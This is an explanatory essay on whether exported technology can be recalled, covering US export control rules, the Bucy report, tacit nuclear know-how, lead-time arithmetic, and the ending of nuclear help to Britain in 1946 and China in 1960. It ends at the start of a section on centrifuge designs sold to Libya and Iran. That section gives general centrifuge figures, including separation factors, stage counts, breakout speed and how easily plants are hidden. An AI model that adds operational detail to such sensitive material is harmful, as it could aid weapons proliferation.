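# Can exported technology be recalled? What reinstated export controls can recover

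## What recalling a technology would mean

An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government licence. American governments long treated such controls as a wartime measure. According to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, the United States had no legal means before 1940 of stopping peacetime sales of militarily useful products to likely enemies, and American firms could sell almost anything to Germany, Italy or Japan. In 1940 Congress gave the President the power to block such exports for two years, then kept extending it. The Export Control Act of 1949 continued the wartime system into the Cold War. That same year, the United States and its allies founded CoCom, a committee through which they coordinated their controls against communist countries until 1994.

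Governments sometimes relax export controls or grant licences they later regret. By the time they tighten the rules again, the technology is already in another country. A reinstated control is one that a government imposes or restores after the technology has left. A recall is any attempt to undo the transfer, by having the technology returned, destroyed or disabled, or by withdrawing support for it. How much either can achieve depends on what was exported and what the government wants back.

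### How an export control works

The American rules for "dual-use" items, meaning civilian items with military applications, have the usual parts of an export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, runs these controls. Under the ten general prohibitions in its *Part 736*, as they stood in April 2026, an exporter needs no licence unless the regulations require one. Whether they do depends on five facts: what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and whether the exporter is otherwise helping a weapons project or a military intelligence service, for instance by financing it or forwarding its freight.

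The exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. The list covers equipment, materials, software and "technology", which includes data and know-how, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* explains. The exporter then checks a chart of countries to see whether an item with that entry needs a licence for its destination. The Entity List names foreign organisations, and a supplier needs a licence to send them anything their listing covers, even if another firm in the same country could receive the same item without one. End-use rules require a licence when the exporter knows that an item will serve certain purposes, such as a missile programme or certain kinds of supercomputing and chip manufacture. Under re-export rules, a buyer abroad may need American permission to sell an American machine to a third country. The rules also cover some foreign-made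 products, if these contain more than a set share of controlled American content or come directly from American technology.

All of these rules govern future acts, such as a shipment, a resale, a lesson or a repair. The government can refuse permission for the act and punish anyone who goes ahead without it. Its power is therefore greatest while the goods are still in the exporter's warehouse. It keeps some power while they are in transit. If the Bureau of Industry and Security informs an exporter that a shipment already on its way needs a licence, the exporter must stop until it has one.

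Once an item has been delivered, the government has much less left to license. The tenth general prohibition still forbids anyone to service, move, finance or resell an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it, and nobody may keep relying on a licence after notice that the Bureau has revoked it. But a shipment that was lawful when it left does not become a violation because the control list changed later. A new control can apply to the next spare part or software update for a machine without giving the government any claim to the machine itself.

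### Goods, know-how, files and access

Goods are the easiest things to recall. A machine or a fuel rod is in one place at a time, inspectors can find it, and it can be shipped back. It also wears out, and a complicated machine needs parts and service that perhaps only its maker can supply.

People carry know-how, the detailed knowledge of how to design, make and run something, with them and teach it to others. American law requires a licence to release some of it to foreigners, but licences have rarely been refused. In 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the Bureau of Industry and Security denied three of 482 licence applications to release controlled technology and know-how to Chinese nationals. Firms may not have applied when they expected a refusal, so the number of denials probably understates what the rule held back.

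Someone who sends a file, such as a drawing, a program or the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds the file can run it), still has the original and cannot tell how many copies exist a week later. Deleting one copy achieves nothing if another survives. By contrast, a customer who uses chips in a foreign data centre over a network never possesses them, and the owner can end access by closing the account. The customer still keeps anything already made with the chips.

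Large transfers usually combine several forms of technology. A company that sells a factory abroad supplies machines, drawings and months of instruction. A later government that regrets the sale can restrict spare parts, but it can do very little about what the buyer's staff have already learned.

### Three aims of a recall

People who want to undo a technology transfer may have any of three aims. They may want the machine returned or disabled in place. They may want to stop its further use by cutting off fuel, parts, maintenance or network access, regardless of who keeps the hardware. Or they may want to regain the lead, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level.

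Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. A state may hand back every machine after its engineers have learned to build their own. A factory may run for years on stockpiled parts while its technology falls further behind the best. A government that recovers nothing may still see its lead grow. Anyone who judges a reinstated control therefore has to specify which result they are judging. A factory that still runs is a failure if the purpose was to stop use, but it may not matter if the purpose was to keep ahead.

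### The Bucy report

*An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), from the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, is a classic official statement of the argument that a technology transfer cannot be recalled. The Board's task force, led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of Texas Instruments, studied transfers to communist countries in four industries (airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics). Executives of firms in these industries, including Boeing, General Electric and Intel, made up most of the four subcommittees. All four concluded that controlling design and manufacturing know-how mattered most. The Bucy report, as it became known, says that releasing such know-how "is an irreversible decision". The supplier can neither take it back nor control it afterwards, and the receiver gains a competence it can build on.

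The task force defined know-how as the detail of how to do things. People acquire this detail slowly and are unlikely to give it away by accident, but they can teach it. On this basis, the task force ranked 17 ways in which firms transfer technology. Turnkey factories, which the supplier builds and hands over ready to run, came first, followed by licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, technical exchanges with continuing contact, and training. Consulting and engineering documents were in the middle. Product sales without maintenance and operating data came fourteenth, and commercial literature and trade exhibits came last.

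The rank depended on how actively the supplier took part. For example, licences with extensive teaching ranked second, licences with know-how ranked ninth, and licences without know-how, which give little more than a legal right to produce, ranked thirteenth.

The ranking is based on opinion. Each subcommittee graded the mechanisms from low to high for its own industry, and the task force called the result "obviously arbitrary" and warned against treating it as a measurement. The ranking deserves some weight because four groups from very different industries gave similar grades. But the firms involved sold finished products, and they had an interest in a finding that such sales did little harm.

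The task force held that engineers rarely learn how to make the current generation of a product by taking one apart, so officials should judge a product by what it enables its user to do. One exception was a "keystone" machine, the one special tool that completes a production line of otherwise general-purpose equipment. It could let a country with some industry of its own multiply its output quickly. Large computers were another exception, because simply having them gave a country trained programmers and technicians, whom it could move to military work. Selling a product can therefore transfer know-how, though mostly about how to use it and much less about how to make it.

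The claim of irreversibility covers know-how but not products. For products, the task force discussed "deterrents", including end-use statements, in which the buyer declares a civilian purpose, and safeguards such as seller's staff on the site, monthly accounts of how a large computer had been used, or maintenance that only Americans could perform. It granted that conditions on product sales might have some value if the government enforced them, but doubted that they would reliably expose a diversion, partly because they relied on the seller to report its own customer. It also had little confidence in re-export rules, which foreign governments regarded as American policy and had little wish to enforce. When the United States learned of a violation, it might refuse further sales of supporting products for the same use, or deny the exporter licences for a time. These measures would not get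 a computer back, but they show that a supplier can still have something to withhold after delivering a product, unlike after completing a course of instruction.

In the task force's view, controls protect lead time, which it called "extremely perishable". The follower can close the gap even if nobody teaches it, because it benefits from the general spread of knowledge as well as its own efforts, while the leader has to find each step for itself.

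How fast this happens depends on the kind of advance. Evolutionary advances are small improvements that people make in the daily practice of a technology. Revolutionary advances are jumps based on a conceptual departure from current practice. Where both countries are on the same evolutionary track, the task force expected the gap to narrow even with controls, which could only provide a useful delay. A revolutionary jump is easier to protect because few people have mastered the new technique, they know it is valuable, and outsiders may first have to build up a different kind of experience. The task force therefore advised the government to refuse an export that would be a revolutionary step for the receiving country, and to consider allowing one that would be only evolutionary.

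### Whether know-how can be lost

A supplier may be unable to take know-how back, but know-how can still fade. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that this is true even of the know-how for building atomic bombs. They separated explicit knowledge, which can be written down and copied, from tacit knowledge, which is learned by practice and which written instructions cannot fully convey. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it. Widely stored explicit knowledge will survive anything short of social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge is lost when the people who have it retire or die without training successors. After a long enough break, perhaps two generations, a state that wanted nuclear weapons again would have to repeat something like the original invention, and in that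 qualified sense the world would have "uninvented" them.

Part of the evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists expected the bomb to be easy to design once they had the material for it. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which contains a version of the study, the first staffing plan called for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimentalists and twenty assistants. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered around 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from jobs that had looked trivial in theory, such as casting high explosive without cracks or bubbles and setting it off at every point at almost the same moment.

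The two researchers also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The staff did not think computer programs had replaced judgement. They counted a prediction as pretty good if the explosion came within 25 percent of it.

The history of copying supports the same conclusion, though other obstacles also slowed the copiers. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year, recall that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers set out to copy it and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. They also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so missing skills do not account for the whole delay. Iraq's programme bought vacuum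 furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western firms but still had no bomb by 1991, because it lacked skilled people. But an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also wrecked its reactor and left it with the harder route of separating uranium.

The main objection, which the two researchers largely accept, is that a second attempt to build a nuclear bomb would start further ahead than the first. Everyone now knows that such a bomb works, and roughly which designs worked, so a new programme would not have to pursue several approaches at once, as the Americans did. Many of the skills also survive outside weapons laboratories. Reactor engineers understand how neutrons behave in uranium and plutonium, and makers of anti-tank charges know how to shape a blast. A state content with a crude device might skip much of the work, though nobody is known to have tried this. MacKenzie therefore compares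 the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a programme without preventing it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of skills as a smaller part of lasting disarmament, which he says requires taking apart a whole system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions.

A government that regrets an export also has to rely on people in the other country forgetting what they learned. Skills decay when people stop practising them, but a state that wanted a technology enough to import it will probably go on practising. The supplier controls only when the teaching stops, which may matter a good deal if it stops early. The Defense Science Board described the transfer of know-how as an exchange that normally lasts several years, in which the receiver asks for information, applies it and comes back with new questions. A receiver that loses its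 teachers halfway may have all the drawings but lack the know-how that drawings do not convey.

### How a lead can return when nothing comes back

Getting ahead again is a matter of relative speed, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the leader advances by one unit of capability a year and that the follower is five units behind, so that it stands today where the leader stood five years ago. A transfer cuts this gap to two units, or two years of the leader's progress. The leader then reinstates its controls and gets nothing back. If the follower advances at 0.7 units a year on its own, the gap widens by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 units each year. The leader has three units to make up, which takes 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 years. In general:

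recovery time = (old gap − new gap) ÷ (leader's speed − follower's speed)

The example counts the lead in years of the leader's own progress. Counted as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, two units at 0.7 a year come to almost 2.9 years. The recovery still takes ten years at that speed, because the gap in units is the same. It depends heavily on how fast the follower moves after the transfer:

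| Follower's speed after the transfer (units a year) | Change in the gap each year | Time until the gap is five units again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 6 years |
| 0.7 | +0.3 | 10 years |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | 30 years |
| 1.0 | none | never |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | never; the follower draws level after 20 years |

A transfer that teaches the follower to advance at 1 unit a year thus reduces the leader's advantage by far more than the three units initially transferred. The Defense Science Board drew three curves that fit this arithmetic. A country with weak industry and little research follows a "slow advance path". One that supports research on the American scale, without imported technology, follows a "nominal gain path", and one whose suppliers actively teach it follows a steeper "teaching path". A reinstated control can take a country off the teaching path, but the country will not drop back to its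 old speed if the years of teaching have left it with better engineers and suppliers.

Even a full recovery in this sense does not undo the transfer. Without the transfer, a follower that moved at 0.7 would have fallen from five units behind to eight over the same ten years. The leader's restored five-year lead is therefore three years shorter than it would have been, and that shortfall remains for as long as the speeds hold.

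The figure of 0.7 is also an assumption, and the Bucy task force would have questioned it for many technologies. If the gap on an evolutionary track narrows regardless of controls, the follower's speed is above 1 even without help, and the leader can restore its lead only by making a new jump. The task force therefore wanted vigorous research alongside the controls, and it thought controls slowed the flow of technology most effectively in fields that were changing fast.

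Finally, the example assumes that distance is what matters. Distance matters on a moving frontier, a field in which the best technology improves so fast that older versions lose relative value. But a threshold capability keeps its value once a state has reached it, however far others advance. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because a state with a few crude bombs can still destroy a city with one after its rivals build better ones.

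## Nuclear help withdrawn: Britain after 1946 and China after 1960

The United States and the Soviet Union each taught an ally part of how to make an atomic bomb and then stopped. The American government ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, after British scientists had helped to design the first bombs. The Soviet government called its last nuclear experts home from China in August 1960. Britain tested a bomb six years after losing American help, and China tested one four years after the Soviet experts left.

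A bomb programme relies largely on skilled people to design and assemble the weapon. It also needs large industrial plants to produce the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 in natural uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the fuel. When the help stopped, Britain had people who knew how the weapon worked but no plants, while China had a nearly ready enrichment plant but only a partial account of the weapon.

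### Britain's part in the wartime project

Britain was the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, émigré physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make an extremely efficient explosive. By September 1941 Churchill and his chiefs of staff had accepted a report on how to build such a bomb. The British thought they were ahead in the science and showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project.

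A year later the Americans had launched the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled men to build even a pilot plant for separating uranium isotopes. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called the British research "a dwindling asset". American officials were now reluctant to let British scientists join them.

The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 let British scientists into the Manhattan Project. The two governments pooled their work, and each promised not to use the bomb against an enemy without the other's consent. By then the American project was far ahead of the British one, as *Churchill's Bomb*, Physics Today's review of Graham Farmelo's book, points out. Many of the British scientists went to Los Alamos, where they learned about the bomb by helping to develop it. Peierls led a group, including Klaus Fuchs, that worked on the theory of implosion, in which explosives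 squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates. Frisch ran experiments to find how much material would sustain a chain reaction, and William Penney studied the effects of blast. But the Americans let no British scientist into the factories that produced plutonium.

### The McMahon Act

Britain had several promises that the partnership would outlast the war. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park on "full collaboration" until both sides chose to end it, but Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the agreement. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would keep exchanging scientific information.

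Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. The original bill offered the prospect of some exchange with other countries. In February 1946, while Congress was considering it, news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada, which helped those who wanted more secrecy. A section titled "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". Under the Act President Truman signed in August, anyone who passed on "restricted data", civilian or military, could face the death penalty.

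The Act was meant to preserve what many of its supporters took to be an American secret, not to stop a British bomb. In 1947, officials still had to tell the responsible congressional committee about the promise concerning British consent. The Act is therefore useful evidence of what happens when help stops, but a poor test of whether a government can stop an ally's programme when it tries to.

### What Britain had to do again

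In September 1945, eleven months before the Act, British officials made contingency plans for plutonium production. In January 1947 ministers meeting in secret, without the principal economic ministers, decided to build a bomb. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. Gowing's *Independence and Deterrence*, the official history of the project up to the first test, covers this decision and the difficult negotiations with Washington.

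Penney led the weapon's design. He and his colleagues had to turn what they remembered into drawings and into parts that British workshops could make.

Plutonium production was a larger gap, because working at Los Alamos did not teach anyone how to run a plutonium factory. British engineers built two air-cooled reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, whereas the American production reactors were cooled with river water. The first Windscale plutonium became available in 1952, and Britain exploded a plutonium device that October.

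Some exchange resumed in the meantime, because Britain still had things the Americans wanted. It was receiving half of the uranium shipped from the Congo while the American programme was critically short of ore, and the Quebec Agreement gave it the right of consent over the use of the bomb. After months of negotiation, a settlement known as the modus vivendi gave the United States more uranium and cancelled the Quebec Agreement, and in return Britain could receive some technical information. This exchange became controversial once the Americans learned officially that Britain intended to make weapons, and plutonium production was one of the most disputed subjects.

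After the first Soviet test in 1949, Britain asked the United States for complete collaboration. Brown observes that the Americans had already obtained what they wanted from the settlement. In February 1950 Fuchs, by then head of theoretical physics at the British research centre at Harwell, was exposed as a Soviet spy, and the small remaining chance of a joint programme disappeared.

### How long the Act delayed Britain

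Britain tested its first atomic bomb five years and nine months after deciding, in January 1947, to build one. This took longer than the Manhattan Project or the Soviet copy of its plutonium bomb, even though Britain employed people who had worked on the original bomb.

The Act cannot account for all of the difference. Britain's economy was in a desperate state after the United States abruptly ended Lend-Lease, its programme of wartime supplies, and the government was still paying for troops and a navy across the world. The bomb project would probably have been slow even with American advice.

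The timing of the plutonium is better evidence of a real delay. The test followed within months of the first deliveries from Windscale, which suggests that plutonium production determined its date. The Americans had kept this part of the work from British scientists during the war and were reluctant to discuss it afterwards. Drawings of an American reactor would have saved the British design work and mistakes, but they would still have had to find the steel, concrete and labour.

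Any estimate of the delay also depends on what Britain would have done if the United States had kept cooperating. It might have built the same plants and tested sooner, or it might have relied on American weapons and not tested a bomb in 1952. Churchill, back in office in 1951, was unsure that the country needed its own bombs and thought it should have "the art rather than the article", until his adviser Lord Cherwell persuaded him otherwise. Bevin had argued for a British bomb because the Americans would otherwise have a monopoly. The Act may therefore have slowed the work while making ministers more determined to do it.

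### The hydrogen bomb and the return of cooperation

In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion sets off the fusion of light atoms, which releases far more energy. The United States exploded its first such device a month after Britain's first atomic test. Churchill recommended a British hydrogen bomb in July 1954. What British scientists remembered from Los Alamos was less useful this time, because the Americans did not find the design that worked until 1951, long after the British had left.

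Britain tested its first designs over the Pacific in May and June 1957, but their yields fell short of the intended megaton, the equivalent of a million tons of TNT. A test that November exceeded a megaton, and further tests followed in 1958.

Cooperation returned at about the same time. Brown attributes this largely to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which made American leaders feel vulnerable in the autumn of 1957, and to how skillfully the new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, used the moment. The two countries signed the Mutual Defense Agreement in 1958. Congress amended the law so that the government could share weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Britain thus regained access after it had repeated much of the work, when the United States had little left to gain by keeping it out.

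### What the Soviet Union gave China

Soviet nuclear help to China began with civilian research. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954, Mao expressed interest in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev advised him to spend the money on the economy and rely on Soviet protection, but offered a small research reactor. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), which draws on Chinese and Russian archives and interviews with participants, attributes the offer to the power struggle in Moscow, in which Khrushchev wanted Mao's support. He needed it again in June 1957, after rivals in the Soviet leadership had tried to remove him. Mao backed him, and within four months the Soviet Union had agreed to help China develop the bomb.

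In *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), John Lewis and Xue Litai gave another reason for the Soviet help. They thought that the Soviet programme depended on Chinese uranium and that Moscow had promised full assistance to get it. Shen and Xia consider this inaccurate, pointing to a revised accord of 1956 under which the Soviet Union withdrew its investment and left China to run the mining. But Ichikawa found in *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”* (2019) that the heads of the Soviet nuclear industry did mention the uranium of China and other allies when they urged the Party to export more nuclear technology. The motive affects how secure the help was, because needing the ore would have given the Soviet Union a reason to continue, whereas Khrushchev's political debt no longer gave him one once his position was safe.

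In an agreement of 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised to help China build a complete atomic industry. It agreed to provide a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that an enrichment plant processes. A supplementary agreement of September 1958 listed the projects and set their completion for 1959 or 1960.

Much of this arrived. The research reactor started up in June 1958, and the Soviet Union formally handed it over that September, along with a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for experiments. The Soviets also sent gaseous diffusion machines, which concentrate uranium-235 by repeatedly pumping uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers. They even dismantled an electromagnetic separator at a Moscow institute, including its 250 tons of magnets, and shipped it to China.

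The training was just as extensive. Chinese physicists worked at the socialist countries' joint research institute in Dubna, near Moscow, and some 260 Chinese trained in nuclear engineering and design. Accounts differ on how many Soviet specialists came to China for the nuclear programme. A former Chinese vice minister recalled more than 1,000 in his ministry alone, while the figure in Russian sources is 640. In the summer of 1958, three weapon designers from Arzamas-16, the Soviet nuclear weapons centre, lectured in China on the physics of the bomb, its explosive charge and its casing.

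Moscow set limits even at the height of the cooperation. The lecturers could discuss only a 1951 bomb, and each had to keep to the part he had been responsible for. Soviet leaders refused to share a newer design. When a missile expert asked whether he could go beyond the equipment already delivered, he was told not to answer Chinese questions. According to a study by Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng that Shen and Xia cite, the Soviet Union shared advanced technology for the research reactor but withheld it for the enrichment plant, including the diffusion barrier. These limits probably protected more than the later withdrawal could, since China never received what the lecturers left out.

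### The withdrawal of 1959 and 1960

Khrushchev changed his mind after August 1958, when China, without consulting him, shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival government in Taiwan. He feared that Mao would drag the Soviet Union into a war with the United States. China also delayed giving the Soviets an unexploded American missile that had landed on its territory, and then handed it over without a crucial sensor. Khrushchev concluded that, unless relations improved, the later China mastered atomic technology, the better.

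Soviet officials first delayed sending the teaching model of the bomb. They asked China to build a special storeroom, rejected it as insecure, then approved an improved version but still did not send the model. According to a later Russian account, the model and its documents sat in guarded railway wagons for about half a year.

On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it would withhold the model for the time being, because news of the transfer might wreck the nuclear test-ban talks with the United States and Britain. The Soviet leaders added that China would lose nothing by waiting, since it would need at least two years to produce fissile material and would have no use for the full technical data before then.

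Shen and Xia see the refusal as a warning rather than a complete break. The Soviet Union still sent defence specialists that September and sold China naval technology. But after the two leaderships quarrelled in October, deliveries slowed and Soviet experts received orders to withhold key data. In June 1960 the Soviet Union recalled its experts at the Institute of Atomic Energy. The five who were installing equipment at the enrichment plant in Lanzhou left on 8 July, and by 23 August all the nuclear specialists had gone. They took important blueprints with them, which is the closest this history comes to a literal recall, although some gave documents to their Chinese colleagues before leaving.

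### The plants that stood unfinished

The Soviet Union had promised help with 30 industrial projects, but according to Shen and Xia, only nine were complete by September 1960. Fourteen still lacked finished mechanical designs, and nine had to shut down entirely because equipment and materials had not arrived. Chinese engineers who had not mastered a key process often had to start a project over.

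China was much further along with uranium enrichment than with plutonium production. The official Chinese history, which Ichikawa quotes, describes the Lanzhou enrichment plant as basically complete and relatively well equipped. For the plutonium reactor, workers had only dug the ground and poured concrete for the base, and nobody had decided how to proceed with the reprocessing plant. Ichikawa suggests that this difference partly explains why China made its first bomb from highly enriched uranium.

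The enrichment plant at Lanzhou was basically complete when the Soviet installers left in 1960, but Chinese staff then needed more than three years to produce anything useful for a bomb. They had to finish the plant and learn to run it on their own. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, construction began in 1958 and the plant first produced 90 percent enriched uranium in January 1964.

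The official history has a patriotic purpose and emphasises how inadequate the Soviet help was. Soviet participants had an interest in emphasising how much they had given. Evgenii Negin, one of the weapon designers who lectured in China, later wrote with a colleague that the mission had done almost everything by the time it left, though some mysteries remained for the Chinese. The official history's description of Lanzhou is more credible because its editors had reason to make the plant sound less finished.

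### How long the withdrawal delayed China

China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, and there are several ways to estimate when it would have done so if Soviet help had continued.

The longest estimate of the delay is based on the supplementary agreement of 1958. Enriched uranium could have been available about three years earlier if the Soviet Union had completed the Lanzhou plant by the end of 1960. That timetable was probably too optimistic, because it allowed little more than two years to build a difficult plant in a country with a weak industrial base.

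The letter of June 1959 implies a somewhat shorter delay. The earliest date it gave was two years away, in the middle of 1961, two and a half years before Lanzhou produced weapon-grade uranium. A later date would make the delay shorter still. But the writers were explaining why China did not yet need a sample bomb, so they had a reason to make the wait sound long.

Chinese plans suggest much less delay. In June 1958, while the Soviet Union was still helping freely, Mao said that ten years would be enough to build atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles. After the refusal of 1959, the ministry in charge planned to make a breakthrough in three years, master the technology in five and have a stock of bombs in eight. China tested its first bomb a little over five years after the refusal. *China's Nuclear Programme*, an online article that draws on Liu and Liu's study, reports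 their view that China stayed on course for a test in 1964 or 1965.

The estimates run from almost nothing to about three years, and the historical record gives little basis for narrowing them. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous campaign of rapid industrialisation, disrupted China in the same period, and the Nuclear Museum names it as another cause of slower weapons research. In response to the withdrawal, Premier Zhou Enlai told the ministry to cut some programmes and concentrate on the most urgent problems, and called on the whole economy to support it. Any visible delay is therefore what remained after this effort. Shen and Xia give no number, but write that the withdrawal might have slowed the programme considerably and may have strengthened Mao's resolve.

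The refusal of the sample bomb and the recall of the experts also affected different parts of the programme, so their delays cannot be added together. According to *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024), Chinese designers began to explore the science of the weapon in early 1960 and submitted a preliminary theoretical design in March 1963. Lanzhou produced weapon-grade uranium ten months later. The plant was probably the slower part, and if so, the refusal of the sample bomb delayed China little. If the experts had stayed and Lanzhou had opened in 1961, the test would have had to wait for the designers, and a sample bomb would have helped them a great deal. This inference is uncertain because a theoretical design is not yet a working device, and the engineers may have needed part of 1964 regardless of when the uranium arrived.

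### A hydrogen bomb without a teacher

China's work on the hydrogen bomb gives a better idea of what it could do alone. Liu Jie, the minister in charge of the nuclear programme, had asked the head of the Soviet expert team how a hydrogen bomb differed from an atomic one, and received no satisfactory answer. He concluded that Moscow would never share the technology. In December 1960, four months after the experts left, a Chinese institute set up a separate group to study hydrogen bomb theory. The group grew to nearly 40 people.

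One piece of Soviet knowledge sent the Chinese in the wrong direction. In 1963 the weapons institute began with the "layer cake", a Soviet design that alternates layers of fissile material and fusion fuel. The institute had some of the design but not all the data, and Zhang could not establish how it got what it had. After about a year the group concluded that the layer cake could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb, because adding fusion fuel raised the yield only up to a point, but designers returned to it in 1965 before giving it up.

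Chinese weapons researchers also searched published sources. They borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from a Beijing library and found one sentence of interest, which credited the American physicist Edward Teller with a brilliant idea but did not describe it. Zhou Guangzhao, a deputy director of the theoretical division, noticed in magazine photographs that nuclear missiles were long cylinders, whereas a layer-cake bomb would have been a large sphere. He argued that the hydrogen bomb must work on a different principle.

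China tested that principle successfully in December 1966, two years and two months after its first atomic bomb. None of the four earlier nuclear powers had made the step as quickly. The Soviet Union had supplied no working design, but it had helped train some of the people involved, and withdrawing its help in 1960 could not undo that training. Zhou had done research at Dubna, and he later praised the free discussion there and how quickly the laboratory absorbed new results.

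### What people remembered and what the plants required

The dates of the two programmes compare as follows.

| | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| End of help | August 1946 | June 1959 (sample bomb refused); August 1960 (last experts gone) |
| Knowledge of the weapon | Experience of designing one at Los Alamos | Lectures on a Soviet bomb of 1951 |
| Plants for fissile material | None | Enrichment plant nearly complete; plutonium reactor at its foundations |
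| First weapon material from its own plants | 1952 | January 1964 |
| First atomic test | October 1952 | October 1964 |
| First successful hydrogen bomb test | 1957 | December 1966 |

In both countries the test came less than a year after the plants first delivered weapon material. Two cases are a small sample, but they fit the view that a cut-off does more harm to a half-built factory than to a trained scientist. Penney still knew how an implosion bomb worked after the cut-off. At Lanzhou, missing parts and processes held up the work regardless of how well the staff understood the physics. But much of what the staff lacked was also know-how, including the tacit knowledge that comes from running such a plant, which the British at Los Alamos and the Chinese students at Dubna had little chance to acquire.

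The withdrawals did not keep Britain or China from getting the bomb, which is a serious failure for a threshold capability. But neither supplier was simply trying to prevent this. Congress was guarding secrets in general, and Khrushchev wanted China to get the bomb as late as possible. By his standard, a delay of two or three years would have been a modest success.

It is less certain that he gained those years, and any gain has to be weighed against the time Soviet help had already saved China. Soviet leaders and scientists claimed that their help had shortened the Chinese programme by at least 15 years. *China's Nuclear Programme* rejects this claim, which flattered the people who made it. But Shen and Xia also conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. If the help saved China at least about three years, the withdrawal took back only part of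 that time.

Moscow also lost influence by withdrawing its help. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal of the sample bomb a blunder, because it came too late to stop the Chinese project and left the Soviet Union with no leverage over it. In the 1959 letter, Moscow had promised to reconsider in two years. When the two years were up, the experts had been gone for almost a year and the Chinese were finishing the Lanzhou plant without them.

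## Centrifuge designs in Libya and Iran

The plant at Lanzhou enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which takes hundreds or thousands of large compressors and a great deal of electricity. Gas centrifuges do the same work in a much smaller building with far less power. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs from a European company and took them to Pakistan. He later sold centrifuge technology to Libya and Iran.

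Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003 and let the United States and Britain remove nearly all of its centrifuge equipment. Iran kept its engineers and its enrichment industry, but in 2015 it accepted limits on how it used them. Because Khan had sold the technology in secret, governments that wanted to undo the sales had no export licence to revoke or contract to enforce, and had to rely on agreement, pressure or force.

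### How a gas centrifuge works

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas very fast. The spin pushes the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, towards the wall slightly more strongly than the lighter ones, which contain uranium-235. Circulation inside the cylinder then carries the lighter gas to the top and the heavier gas to the bottom, and separate pipes draw them off. A single machine enriches little uranium, and only slightly, so engineers connect many into a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the output.

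Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and R. Scott Kemp, writing in Physics Today (2008), explained that centrifuge plants are hard to control partly because operators can quickly switch them from reactor fuel to weapon-grade uranium. The separation factor is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream, divided by the same ratio in the waste. It is typically 1.2 to 1.5 for a centrifuge and no more than 1.004 for gaseous diffusion. Even early centrifuges therefore need only 30 to 40 stages to reach the enrichment used in weapons, and each machine holds just a few grams of gas. Operators of a plant that makes reactor fuel can feed their product back in and start making weapon-grade uranium within days.

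A centrifuge plant is also easy to hide. It uses about 160 watts per square metre, as much as an average food services building, while a diffusion plant uses about 10,000. Most of a centrifuge plant's pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so little gas leaks out. Nobody can detect the traces from more than a few kilometres away, so inspectors would have to know roughly where to look.

In 1960, officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission judged centrifuges slightly more attractive than plutonium reactors to a state that wanted a bomb, according to documents reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). Reactors had a proven record, but they needed more specialised equipment, labour and uranium, and were difficult to hide. A reactor also runs on fuel that its supplier can sometimes take back,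 whereas a centrifuge plant makes the fuel itself. A state with the drawings can order the parts from ordinary engineering firms in several countries, none of which needs to know what the whole machine is for.

### From the Netherlands to Pakistan

West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain agreed in March 1970 to develop the centrifuge together. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, their industrial partners founded a joint company, Urenco, the following year to sell enrichment to power companies.

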